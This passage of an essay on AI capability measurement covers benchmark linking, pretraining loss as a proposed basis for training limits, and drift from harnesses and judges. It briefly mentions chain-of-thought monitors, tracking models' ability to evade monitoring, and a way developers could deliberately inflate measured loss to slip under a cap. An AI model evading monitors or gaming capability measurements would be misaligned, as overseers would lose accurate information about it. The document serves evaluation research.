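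The Naval Observatory kept errors from accumulating this way by checking its clocks against the stars, but a chain of benchmarks has no such reference. In practice, Ho and colleagues fit all the benchmarks together, and two benchmarks may be connected by many routes through shared models, which lets some of the errors cancel. But benchmarks released years apart share few models, so there are fewest routes for long comparisons, which need them most.

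Yang and colleagues tested whether linked scales can predict results left out of the calculation. They studied policies, the programs that control robots, on four simulated benchmarks in which a robot arm handles objects. Their data covered 44 policies released between 2022 and 2026, 212 test cases and 395,092 trials. They used the one-parameter model, expressed on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

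For each policy tested on at least two benchmarks, they hid all its results on one and predicted them from the others. Over 61 cases, the predicted average score was off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for a simple guess based on how other policies had done on the same tasks. When they hid the results of two policies, the scale put them in the right order 71% to 85% of the time.

This is good evidence that linking works between benchmarks that share policies. It is much harder to check between benchmarks that are far apart in difficulty. Yang and colleagues estimate that the median task in the newest benchmark, RoboDojo, is about 1,200 times as difficult as the median task in LIBERO, from 2023. A policy that succeeded half the time on the LIBERO task would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts on the RoboDojo task, so a direct comparison would reveal almost nothing. The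 1,200-fold figure therefore depends on links through intermediate benchmarks, and only 13 policies had results on both a benchmark with one robot arm and a benchmark with two. Yang and colleagues also estimate that benchmarks become 8.5 times as difficult each year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 36.

### When models have different strengths

A watch calibration works because the two clocks measure the same quantity. Linking tests through models similarly assumes that a model's scores on both tests depend on the same capability. Epoch AI found some support for this. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The single capability number also predicted scores well on the most widely used benchmarks, with an average R² of 0.81 for those with more than 40 results.

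The prediction errors follow a pattern, though. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the developers emphasised different skills. They also cite an analysis of much the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics.

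If models have different strengths, the result depends on which models are used to link the tests. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software benchmarks alone, Astra performs like a model at 164 and Fable 5.1 like one at 167. If an evaluator links a new software test to the general scale through Astra alone, the test will look two points too hard because Astra will do worse than its 166 implies. If the evaluator uses Fable 5.1 instead, the same test will look three points too easy. The five-point difference is about four months of progress at the recent rate.

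Using many models from several developers reduces this problem, provided their strengths vary. It doesn't help if a whole generation of models changes in the same direction. For example, if all developers shift their focus from general knowledge to software in the same year, every model that could link the old knowledge tests to the new software tests will have the same bias.

### When a test's difficulty changes

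Ho and colleagues give each benchmark one difficulty for all years and all harnesses, but the difficulty a model faces can change. A better harness makes the same tasks easier for a model, and so does having the answers in its training data. The calculation cannot separate easier tests from more capable models, so it may count the change as progress. Epoch AI runs its own tests consistently, but the outside scores often come from different harnesses. When a model had scores from several settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest.

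They checked for one cause of such changes by splitting recent benchmarks into those for which a major developer had reported a result and those for which none had. If developers were tuning their models to the benchmarks they advertise, capabilities estimated from those benchmarks should be higher. The estimates were higher by 0.12 units on average, or two to three months of progress, but random splits often produced differences of similar size. The test would have missed tuning that raised scores equally in both groups.

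Even when a benchmark stays the same, its estimated difficulty can change. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them. Nearly all the scores were at the flat bottom of the curve, which makes its midpoint hard to estimate. The estimate should improve as better models arrive, and earlier scores on the index may change as a result.

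### What averages hide

Item response theory was designed for answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a whole benchmark. They did this because only average scores are published for many benchmarks, and using them allowed far more tests to be included. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves and enters both, it therefore counts for about twice as much, although no model has answered any new questions.

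A test's average score may also fail to follow a logistic curve. If half the questions have a difficulty of −3 and half have a difficulty of +3, a model at −1 will average 45% and a model at +1 will average 55%, because both can answer most of the easy questions and few of the hard ones. A logistic curve fitted to these two scores has a slope of 0.2 and predicts 73% for a model at +5, which would really score 94%. An evaluator with results for each question would see the two groups and would not need a single slope.

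*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish item-level results. Every benchmark run already produces them, but evaluators usually discard them after calculating the average. To show what is lost, the paper compares the scores of 66 older models on MMLU with those of 72 newer models on MMLU-Pro, which its makers designed to be harder. The newer models scored markedly higher, but readers can't tell from the averages whether the models had become more capable, the test had become too easy, or the answers had leaked.

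The paper presents OpenEval, an archive built to show that publication is practical. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. For each response, it records the input, the settings used and the score. Each set of questions has responses from between 11 and 252 models, so some tests would be much easier to link than others.

Results for individual questions would also let evaluators link tests through shared questions, as school examiners do. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it left at least 102 of the old tasks unchanged, which could serve as anchors. If models' relative results on these tasks stayed the same while their time horizons moved apart, the new and revised tasks would be the cause. An evaluator could drop an anchor that had suddenly become easy for every new model and recalculate the link without it.

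Publishing questions and answers helps future models learn them. The paper considers this risk manageable and proposes that the community keep records of how questions have been used and report any leaks. Linking old and new tests requires only a code for each question, the exact version of the model and harness, and whether each answer was right, so the keepers of a reference suite could release that data and keep the questions private.

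## A fixed text as the reference: pretraining loss since GPT-3.5

Evaluators could avoid long chains of linked tests by giving every model the same test, but on most benchmarks the best models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Language models learn by predicting text, and a long text stays useful as a test for longer because no model can predict every word of a text it has not seen. An evaluator can therefore keep one text for years and measure how well each new model predicts it.

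OpenAI released a series of this kind on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) showed how well 13 of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted the same sample of code. The sample came from OpenAI's own codebase, and the company had kept it out of the models' training data.

### How to score a prediction

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, and pretraining loss describes only that model. Later stages, above all reinforcement learning, reward the model for results such as solving a problem or writing code that works.

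Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in the text:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ

Here T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the model assigned to token t given the tokens before it. A lower loss is better. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

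Suppose a text has only two tokens, a closing bracket that is easy to guess and a variable name that is harder. An old model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a new model gives them 0.8 and 0.3.

Old model: −(ln 0.8 + ln 0.2) / 2 = 0.92, a perplexity of 2.5

New model: −(ln 0.8 + ln 0.3) / 2 = 0.71, a perplexity of 2.04

The old model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens.

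*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that the same number measures compression. Storing a token to which the model gave probability p takes at least −log₂ p bits, if the recipient has the same model. A file of a million such tokens would take 165 kilobytes with the old model, at 1.32 bits per token, and 129 kilobytes with the new one, at 1.03. Pachocki bases his case for the measure on this connection. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from training a good compressor, and that the many other techniques developers use mostly make use of it.

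### What OpenAI published and proposed

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 of about 0.91. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss then changed little through GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a temporary improvement with the larger GPT-4.5. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was below 0.8 by late 2026.

Pachocki wants developers to use such figures for the common limits he proposed. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. (At 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, each token is on average as uncertain as a coin toss.) One milestone he suggests for crossing a limit is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He argues that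 a limit on loss would work however much of the research AI had taken over. Unlike a limit on computing power, it would also bind a developer that had learned to train better models with the same computing power.

He cautioned that the limits should rest on "perplexity and other measurements", not on perplexity alone. Mowshowitz says OpenAI acknowledges that there is little held-out text.

### The bend in early 2026

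Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second.

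The two rates of decline are more informative than their ratio, because the early rate is close to zero and a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. If the early rate were 0.039 instead of 0.022, the later rate would be only four times as high. Most of the fall before 2026 came from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the early rate depends heavily on how the fit treats one model. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

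Even the lowest figure in that range is a large change, and explanations for it differ. Mowshowitz takes it as further evidence that AI progress is speeding up and will probably continue to. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used its spare computing power, all within a few months. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described the model that appeared around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

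If OpenAI was catching up, the curve should flatten once the backlog runs out, and the four-year average fall of roughly 0.05 a year would then be a better guide to the future than 0.156. If research has sped up, the steep fall should continue. More data could help distinguish these explanations sooner than waiting would. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training. That graph would show whether OpenAI improved the loss by using more computing power or by using it better, but not whether the better methods were new or had gone unused for two years. Losses for the same 13 models on several other texts would test Ord's suggestion.

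METR found no bend at the corresponding time in Epoch AI's capability index or in its own. In a research note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offer a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and both indexes allow them to write a lot. An index can therefore rise while the loss stays the same. As an invented example, suppose better use of these extra tokens added 12 points to an index in 2025 and better prediction added 2, while in 2026 they added 4 and 10. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, but the loss would show a sharp bend.

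### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its own losses, and it published them on 4 December. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The contrast is larger among OpenAI's models:

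| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002, so a regulator who had only the losses would have concluded that the models had barely improved.

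Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the measured loss by reorganising training or reformatting the evaluation. For example, shifting some material from pretraining to a later stage would make the base model look weaker without weakening the finished one.

A cap on loss would also give developers a reason to make their base models score badly, when normally they want them to score well. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), thinks it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while hardly reducing the abilities that matter. For example, a developer could multiply all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over every possible token. The model would still rank the tokens in the same order, but its loss would rise by about 0.1, enough to hide eight months of progress at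 the recent rate. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

The third objection is that a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could use the time below the limit to develop better training methods and have them ready when the limit rose.

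Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap on loss would slow AI progress. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress did not depend on loss. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result holds for the leading laboratories. It might not hold under an actual cap, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

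Anthropic proposes to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than set a single limit. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial. The three measures would cover more than loss does, but two of them are much harder to define than loss, which is the average of a list of logarithms.

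### Loss judged as a clock

That simplicity is loss's main advantage as a reference. The text does not change, and the evaluator needs no answer key or judge and very little harness. The evaluator tests every model on the same passages, so an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss, and its effect largely cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. Loss also has a definite unit, so a fall of 0.1 is the same saving in information per token anywhere on the scale, which is not true of any benchmark score.

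But equal reductions in loss do not necessarily mean equal gains in capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Loss also has a floor, because programmers make some choices that no model could predict. Nobody knows where that floor is for OpenAI's text. As models approach it, their losses will bunch together even if the models keep improving in other ways.

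Pretraining loss leaves out the contribution of reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's figures show differs between models and Ivanov's suggest grows every year. If the contribution were constant, an evaluator could allow for it, as an astronomer allows for a clock that loses half a second every day. Because it varies, loss may be a steady measure of the base model but drift as a measure of what the finished model can do. Evaluators have to decide which of these is the measurand before they can judge how good the reference is.

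An average loss also doesn't show where a model is strong. In the two-token example, a model that gave both tokens a probability of 0.4 would have the same loss as the old model, 0.92, though it would give the variable name twice the probability and the bracket half. Differences between whole subjects can cancel out in the same way. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected in *Paloma* that evaluators usually report one perplexity for a mixed body of text, and they built a benchmark that covers 546 separate domains. OpenAI's sample is narrower, since it is all code from one company.

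It is hard to tell whether that code is still unseen. OpenAI can keep the exact files out of training, and because the codebase is private, copies are less likely to turn up on the public web. But the company's programmers reuse one another's functions, follow the same naming habits and paste old passages into new files, so a model trained on the company's other code can learn these patterns without seeing the held-out sample. Suppose 2% of the tokens are in-house names, and the loss on each is 4.0 for a model unfamiliar with the conventions and 0.5 for a model familiar with them. Familiarity alone would then lower the overall loss by 0.07, which equals about five months of progress at the recent rate or three years at the earlier one. If OpenAI's models helped to write the sample, later models might also predict it better because they had learned from similar output.

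A related criticism is that recent models train on more code than older ones did, so a test on code exaggerates their general improvement. Ivanov's study measured loss on three mixtures of text, one from the web, one of code and one of miscellaneous material, using only text newer than the models' training data. The choice of mixture hardly affected the result, which makes a general bias towards code a less likely explanation. The finding is weaker evidence about OpenAI's sample, because OpenAI used a single dataset, and losses on individual datasets did not always agree as closely as losses on the mixtures.

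### Comparing two laboratories

Anthropic measured its losses on its own code, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's. One text may be harder to predict than the other. Loss is also an average per token, and the laboratories divide text into tokens differently.

Suppose laboratories A and B test their models on the same 1,000-byte file. A's software splits it into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 0.90 per token, and B's splits it into 300, with an average loss of 0.78. A's model predicted the file better, with a total loss of 225 against B's 234, even though B's loss per token is lower. Dividing each total by the number of bytes and by ln 2 gives 0.325 bits per byte for A and 0.338 for B, which can be compared fairly. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to any limit on loss per token. Defenders of OpenAI's proposal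 replied that this is not hard to adjust for.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's own series. GPT-4o split text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for the change. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.86 under the old method would appear as about 0.905. GPT-4o could then have improved on GPT-4 even though the published loss barely changed. The switch would not explain why the curve stayed flat for so long after GPT-4o, unless OpenAI changed the method again.

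According to oaoage, Anthropic says that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Even the slopes are not quite comparable, because taking the difference between two losses removes a constant offset, as it does for two clocks set to different times, but not a difference in scale. If B uses 20% more tokens, an improvement that lowers A's loss by 0.100 lowers B's by only 0.083. Comparing each laboratory's later slope with its own earlier slope removes both the offset and the scale, provided both stayed constant. Using that comparison, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that part of the contrast may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

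A proper calibration would need a common text covering many kinds of writing, a common unit such as bits per byte, and someone both laboratories trusted to run the test. The rules would have to fix how much of the text a model may read before each prediction. A laboratory will not release the weights of its best model, and a text stops being a reliable test once a laboratory has a copy that might reach its training data, so the trusted party would probably have to bring the text into each laboratory's secure systems, run the models there and take away only the losses. A newly written text, like the one Ivanov used, needs no secrecy at first, but next year's models may train on it.

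Open-weight models could provide a cheaper, rougher calibration. Each laboratory would run the same few on its private text and publish their losses. Suppose two such models have losses of 1.10 and 1.00 on A's text and 0.90 and 0.84 on B's. The straight line through these points is

loss on B's text = 0.24 + 0.6 × loss on A's text

By this formula, a model with a loss of 0.80 on A's text would have a loss of about 0.72 on B's. Neither laboratory would have to reveal its text or its own models. Two open-weight models are enough to fit the line but not to estimate its error, so the laboratories would need more. The conversion would also be wrong for a model that predicts its own company's code unusually well. If the newest private models predict both texts better than any open-weight model does, the laboratories would have to extrapolate beyond the points used to fit the formula, where an error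 in its slope would affect the converted loss most.

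## Drift: score changes that come from the measuring set-up

Most capability scores depend on more equipment than pretraining loss, which takes little more than a text and a model to measure. This is especially true for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. If an agent's score rises from 60% to 66% between spring and autumn, the model may have improved, but someone may also have changed the tasks, the harness, the grader, or the service through which the evaluator reaches the model.

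The rise may also be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that the score of an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked.

Drift is a change in the measuring set-up that alters results even though the thing being measured has not changed. Riefler clocks drifted slowly enough for their keepers to predict the rate between star sightings, but an AI evaluator's equipment mostly changes suddenly. A software update can shift every score on the same day, by an amount that no earlier trend could have predicted. Updates are also frequent. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the releases of five coding harnesses and found that four averaged ten or more a week.

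### Tasks that change by themselves

A benchmark's tasks can change even if nobody edits them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, and some of them rely on software packages or websites that other people maintain. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 28 of the tasks, found within months of release even though the makers had reviewed the tasks carefully. Twelve had broken since release because something outside the benchmark had changed. Others had been wrong from the start. In one, the checking program rejected any solution that altered a database file by even a single byte, a rule that was missing from the instructions.

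After repairing the tasks, Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The ranking stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.958, but scores changed by up to 12 points and some agents moved three places. Claude Opus 4.6, run in Anthropic's harness Claude Code, gained over seven points more than the general trend, while the two weakest agents lost ground. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs made little difference to agents that could rarely solve them anyway.

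### Harness and computing resources

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares one Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on computing resources, with the same harness and tasks. The strictest setting stopped any program that exceeded the memory specified for the task. Removing the limits altogether raised the score by six points.

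Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the model solve tasks with methods that need more resources. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing many data-science packages, which uses up the memory if the limit is tight. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The memory limit therefore favours some models over others. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the set-ups are known to match.

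Time limits can matter more. Buchanan and colleagues found that, at the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's harness, Codex, than in a simpler one called Terminus-2. Most of the gap disappeared when the limit was 32 times as long, so the lower score in Terminus-2 was mainly due to slowness. The standard limit is right if the measurand is what an agent can do in a fixed time, but it introduces an error if the measurand is what the agent can do at all. In that case, a faster harness will make the model look more capable.

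Published scores for the same model can also differ widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. But a gap between two single runs reflects chance as well as the harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved one model's score by 27 points on a set of 15 tasks, and repeating another model's run with nothing changed moved its score by 13 points.

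In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) separated the effect of the harness from run-to-run variation by comparing each change of harness with a plain rerun. They ran seven models in three harnesses on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average over four models.

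That average does not rule out large effects on particular models. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower with a third harness, OpenCode, than with the other two. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han traced the first gap mainly to long responses. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. OpenCode lost 33 attempts this way. A model whose responses stay under the limit would not be affected.

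### When the grader changes

Evaluators who use an AI model as the judge often replace it when a better one appears. To see how this changes the scores, an evaluator can have both judges grade the same stored answers. Zhang and Yang (2026) did this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* with 348 research proposals and three pairs of successive judges.

As a judge, Qwen 3.6 gave scores about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score, though it wrote a specific comment on each. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have seen a modest rise in scores.

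Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each fault. If the new judge has shifted all the scores but kept their order, the evaluator can calibrate the judge. If it has changed the order, the evaluator should regrade the old answers or keep the old judge. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is unusable. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 trial gradings are enough to tell which fault is present. In practice the faults overlap: the Qwen change was mostly a shift, but it replaced 37% of the top-rated proposals, 12 percentage points more than regrading with an unchanged judge did.

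Scores can also change when the model that grades the answers is replaced. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, replaced GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6-sol as the judge of 11 models, and most scores fell. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the old one on one measure and 0.66 on another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that different judges came first on different test sets, so choosing one best judge permanently would not solve the problem.

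### One name, several behaviours

A model's name does not fully specify what an evaluator is testing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's identity from the conditions in which it runs, including its settings and whether the evaluator reaches it through an assistant product or an API, the interface that other software uses.

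In the best-known early study of such changes, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%, though neither could distinguish primes from composites. When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to the test, accuracy fell from 84% to 51% over the same period.

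The study also reported that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running, and the test did not check whether the code was correct. The study showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, which mattered to anyone whose software depended on it, but it was much weaker evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable. OpenAI also offered the two versions under separate dated names, so this was a change of model rather than a hidden fault in the service.

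A clearer case of a faulty service began on 5 August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a change in how the company shared requests among its servers raised that figure, which reached 16% in the worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025). Two other faults overlapped with this one, including an error in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips. If a misdirected request succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%, the fault would lower a benchmark score by 0.16 points when it affected 0.8% of requests, which nobody would notice. At 16%, it would lower the score by 3.2 points, as much as many leads between rival models.

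In 2026 users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. On 26 March it introduced a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% on one test. It had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

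The API was unaffected, so an evaluator who tested Claude only through the API would have found nothing wrong, while someone who used Claude Code would have seen a decline. The changes were to the harness, but users knew only the model's name. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first either.

### A frozen model as a check standard

Measurement laboratories look for drift with a check standard, a stable object that they measure repeatedly. If a laboratory weighs the same steel block every morning and one day the reading jumps, the scale has probably changed. For AI, the check standard could be an open-weight model, one whose internal settings anyone can download. An evaluator would run it with every new evaluation and chart its scores. The model has an advantage over a steel block or an invar pendulum because the evaluator can use a checksum, a short number computed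 from a file, to confirm that the copy has not changed. The software and chips that run the model can still change, so the evaluator has to keep a record of those too.

A frozen model on the evaluator's own computers can't reveal a fault in some other company's service. Different sources of drift need different checks:

| What the evaluator keeps and reruns | What a changed result reveals |
|---|---|
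| A known correct solution to each task | A change in the task or its checking program |
| Stored answers with human grades | A change in an AI judge |
| An open-weight model | A change in the tasks, harness or grader |
| Fixed questions for one version of a closed model | A change in the service |

Buchanan and colleagues used the first check, and it caught every task that had broken since release. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested the second by having the current judge regrade a fixed set of answers at intervals and comparing its grades with human grades. A change in the product under test cannot affect those answers, so a shift in their grades must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified the cause correctly in all 60 trials.

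Ben Sghaier and colleagues came closest to using a frozen check model in practice. In their main experiment, they ran one open-weight model in 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code, with 50 tasks and two runs per release. The score averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend.

Whether that range is wide depends on how much the score varies by chance, and their data allow an estimate. Two attempts at a task with success probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one attempt. The two runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, so each score, an average of 100 attempts, has a standard deviation of about

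√(0.123 / (2 × 100)) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. Control limits are usually set three standard deviations from the mean, which here gives 23.1% and 37.9%. The lowest score is at the lower limit and the highest is just above the upper one. Chance alone would rarely produce both in 35 releases, so some updates probably did change the score, even though the harness did not improve overall.

The limits have to be wide because the evaluator checks often. If the evaluator checks weekly and 5% of results fall outside the limits by chance, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. With limits at three standard deviations, it is about 13%. Li found that a common monitoring method, which repeats a test at the 5% significance level after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of trials in which nothing had changed.

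### Why one correction does not fit every model

Suppose an evaluator runs a frozen model ten times and gets an average score of 62%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The limits, set three standard deviations from the average, are 57.5% and 66.5%. After a harness update the model scores 57%, just below the lower limit. The evaluator then runs the old and new harnesses several times on the same day and gets averages of 62% and 57%. Since the tasks and the grader were the same for both, the harness caused the fall.

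Subtracting five points from every other model's old score may not make it comparable with new ones, because a change to the harness can affect models differently. Suppose the new harness no longer asks a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. The frozen model writes fairly long responses, model A writes short ones, and model B writes very long ones. This example is also invented.

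| Model | Old harness | Old score minus 5 | Rerun in new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Model A | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| Model B | 72% | 67% | 63% |

The subtraction leaves B two points ahead of A, but the rerun puts A seven points ahead. The frozen model showed that the harness had changed, but not how much the change had affected A or B.

Even if the update makes the tasks harder for every model in the same way, the loss in percentage points can differ between models. In the one-parameter formula that examiners use, a fall from 62% to 57% is a fall of 0.21 in log-odds. The same fall in log-odds would take a model from 95% to about 94%, whereas subtracting five points would take it to 90%.

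*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used results from 22 agent benchmarks to study how far rankings depend on the match between model and harness. It estimated reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would stay the same if it were repeated under different conditions. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability for models alone by no more than about 0.1, because adding tasks averages out luck with particular tasks but doesn't remove the mismatch between a model and a harness.

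Testing several frozen models would show whether it is safe to apply the same correction to every model's score, but the frozen models would become less representative of new models as they aged. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another. If developers increasingly train their models for the latest harnesses, an update could lower the score of every frozen model and raise the score of every new one.

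Rerunning every model that matters is safer. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now number their releases to show when this is necessary. A change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means evaluators must run the models again. A change in the second means they need only regrade stored results, and a change in the third means the old scores remain valid.

### When an old model is no longer available

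Rerunning works only while the old model is available. Developers regularly withdraw closed models, and outsiders have no copies. If the developer had withdrawn model B before the harness update, the evaluator would have the old score of 72% but no way to discover that the model would now score 63%. The evaluator could not have inferred this nine-point loss from the other two models, since one lost five points and the other lost none.

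If a withdrawn model's answers were stored, evaluators can still correct for a change of grader by having the new grader score them. They can't use stored answers to correct for a change of harness, because a different harness would have led the model to do different things. They could run new models in the old harness instead, but that could underrate the new models.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (internal settings) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it was exploring ways to keep some of them publicly available after retirement. The promise prevents permanent loss, but it does not give outside evaluators the right to run a retired model. OpenAI publishes the dates when it will withdraw models from its API, so evaluators can run a last set of comparisons with the current test harness, but they cannot repeat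 them with later harnesses once a model is withdrawn.

A developer that keeps the weights of its retired models could run them again whenever a major benchmark or harness changed, and publish the new scores without releasing the weights. It would need to keep software and hardware that can still run the models, along with some old questions and the probabilities that each model assigned to its answers. If a retired model no longer closely reproduced those probabilities, the developer would know that its own equipment had drifted.

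## Contamination: when models learn the test

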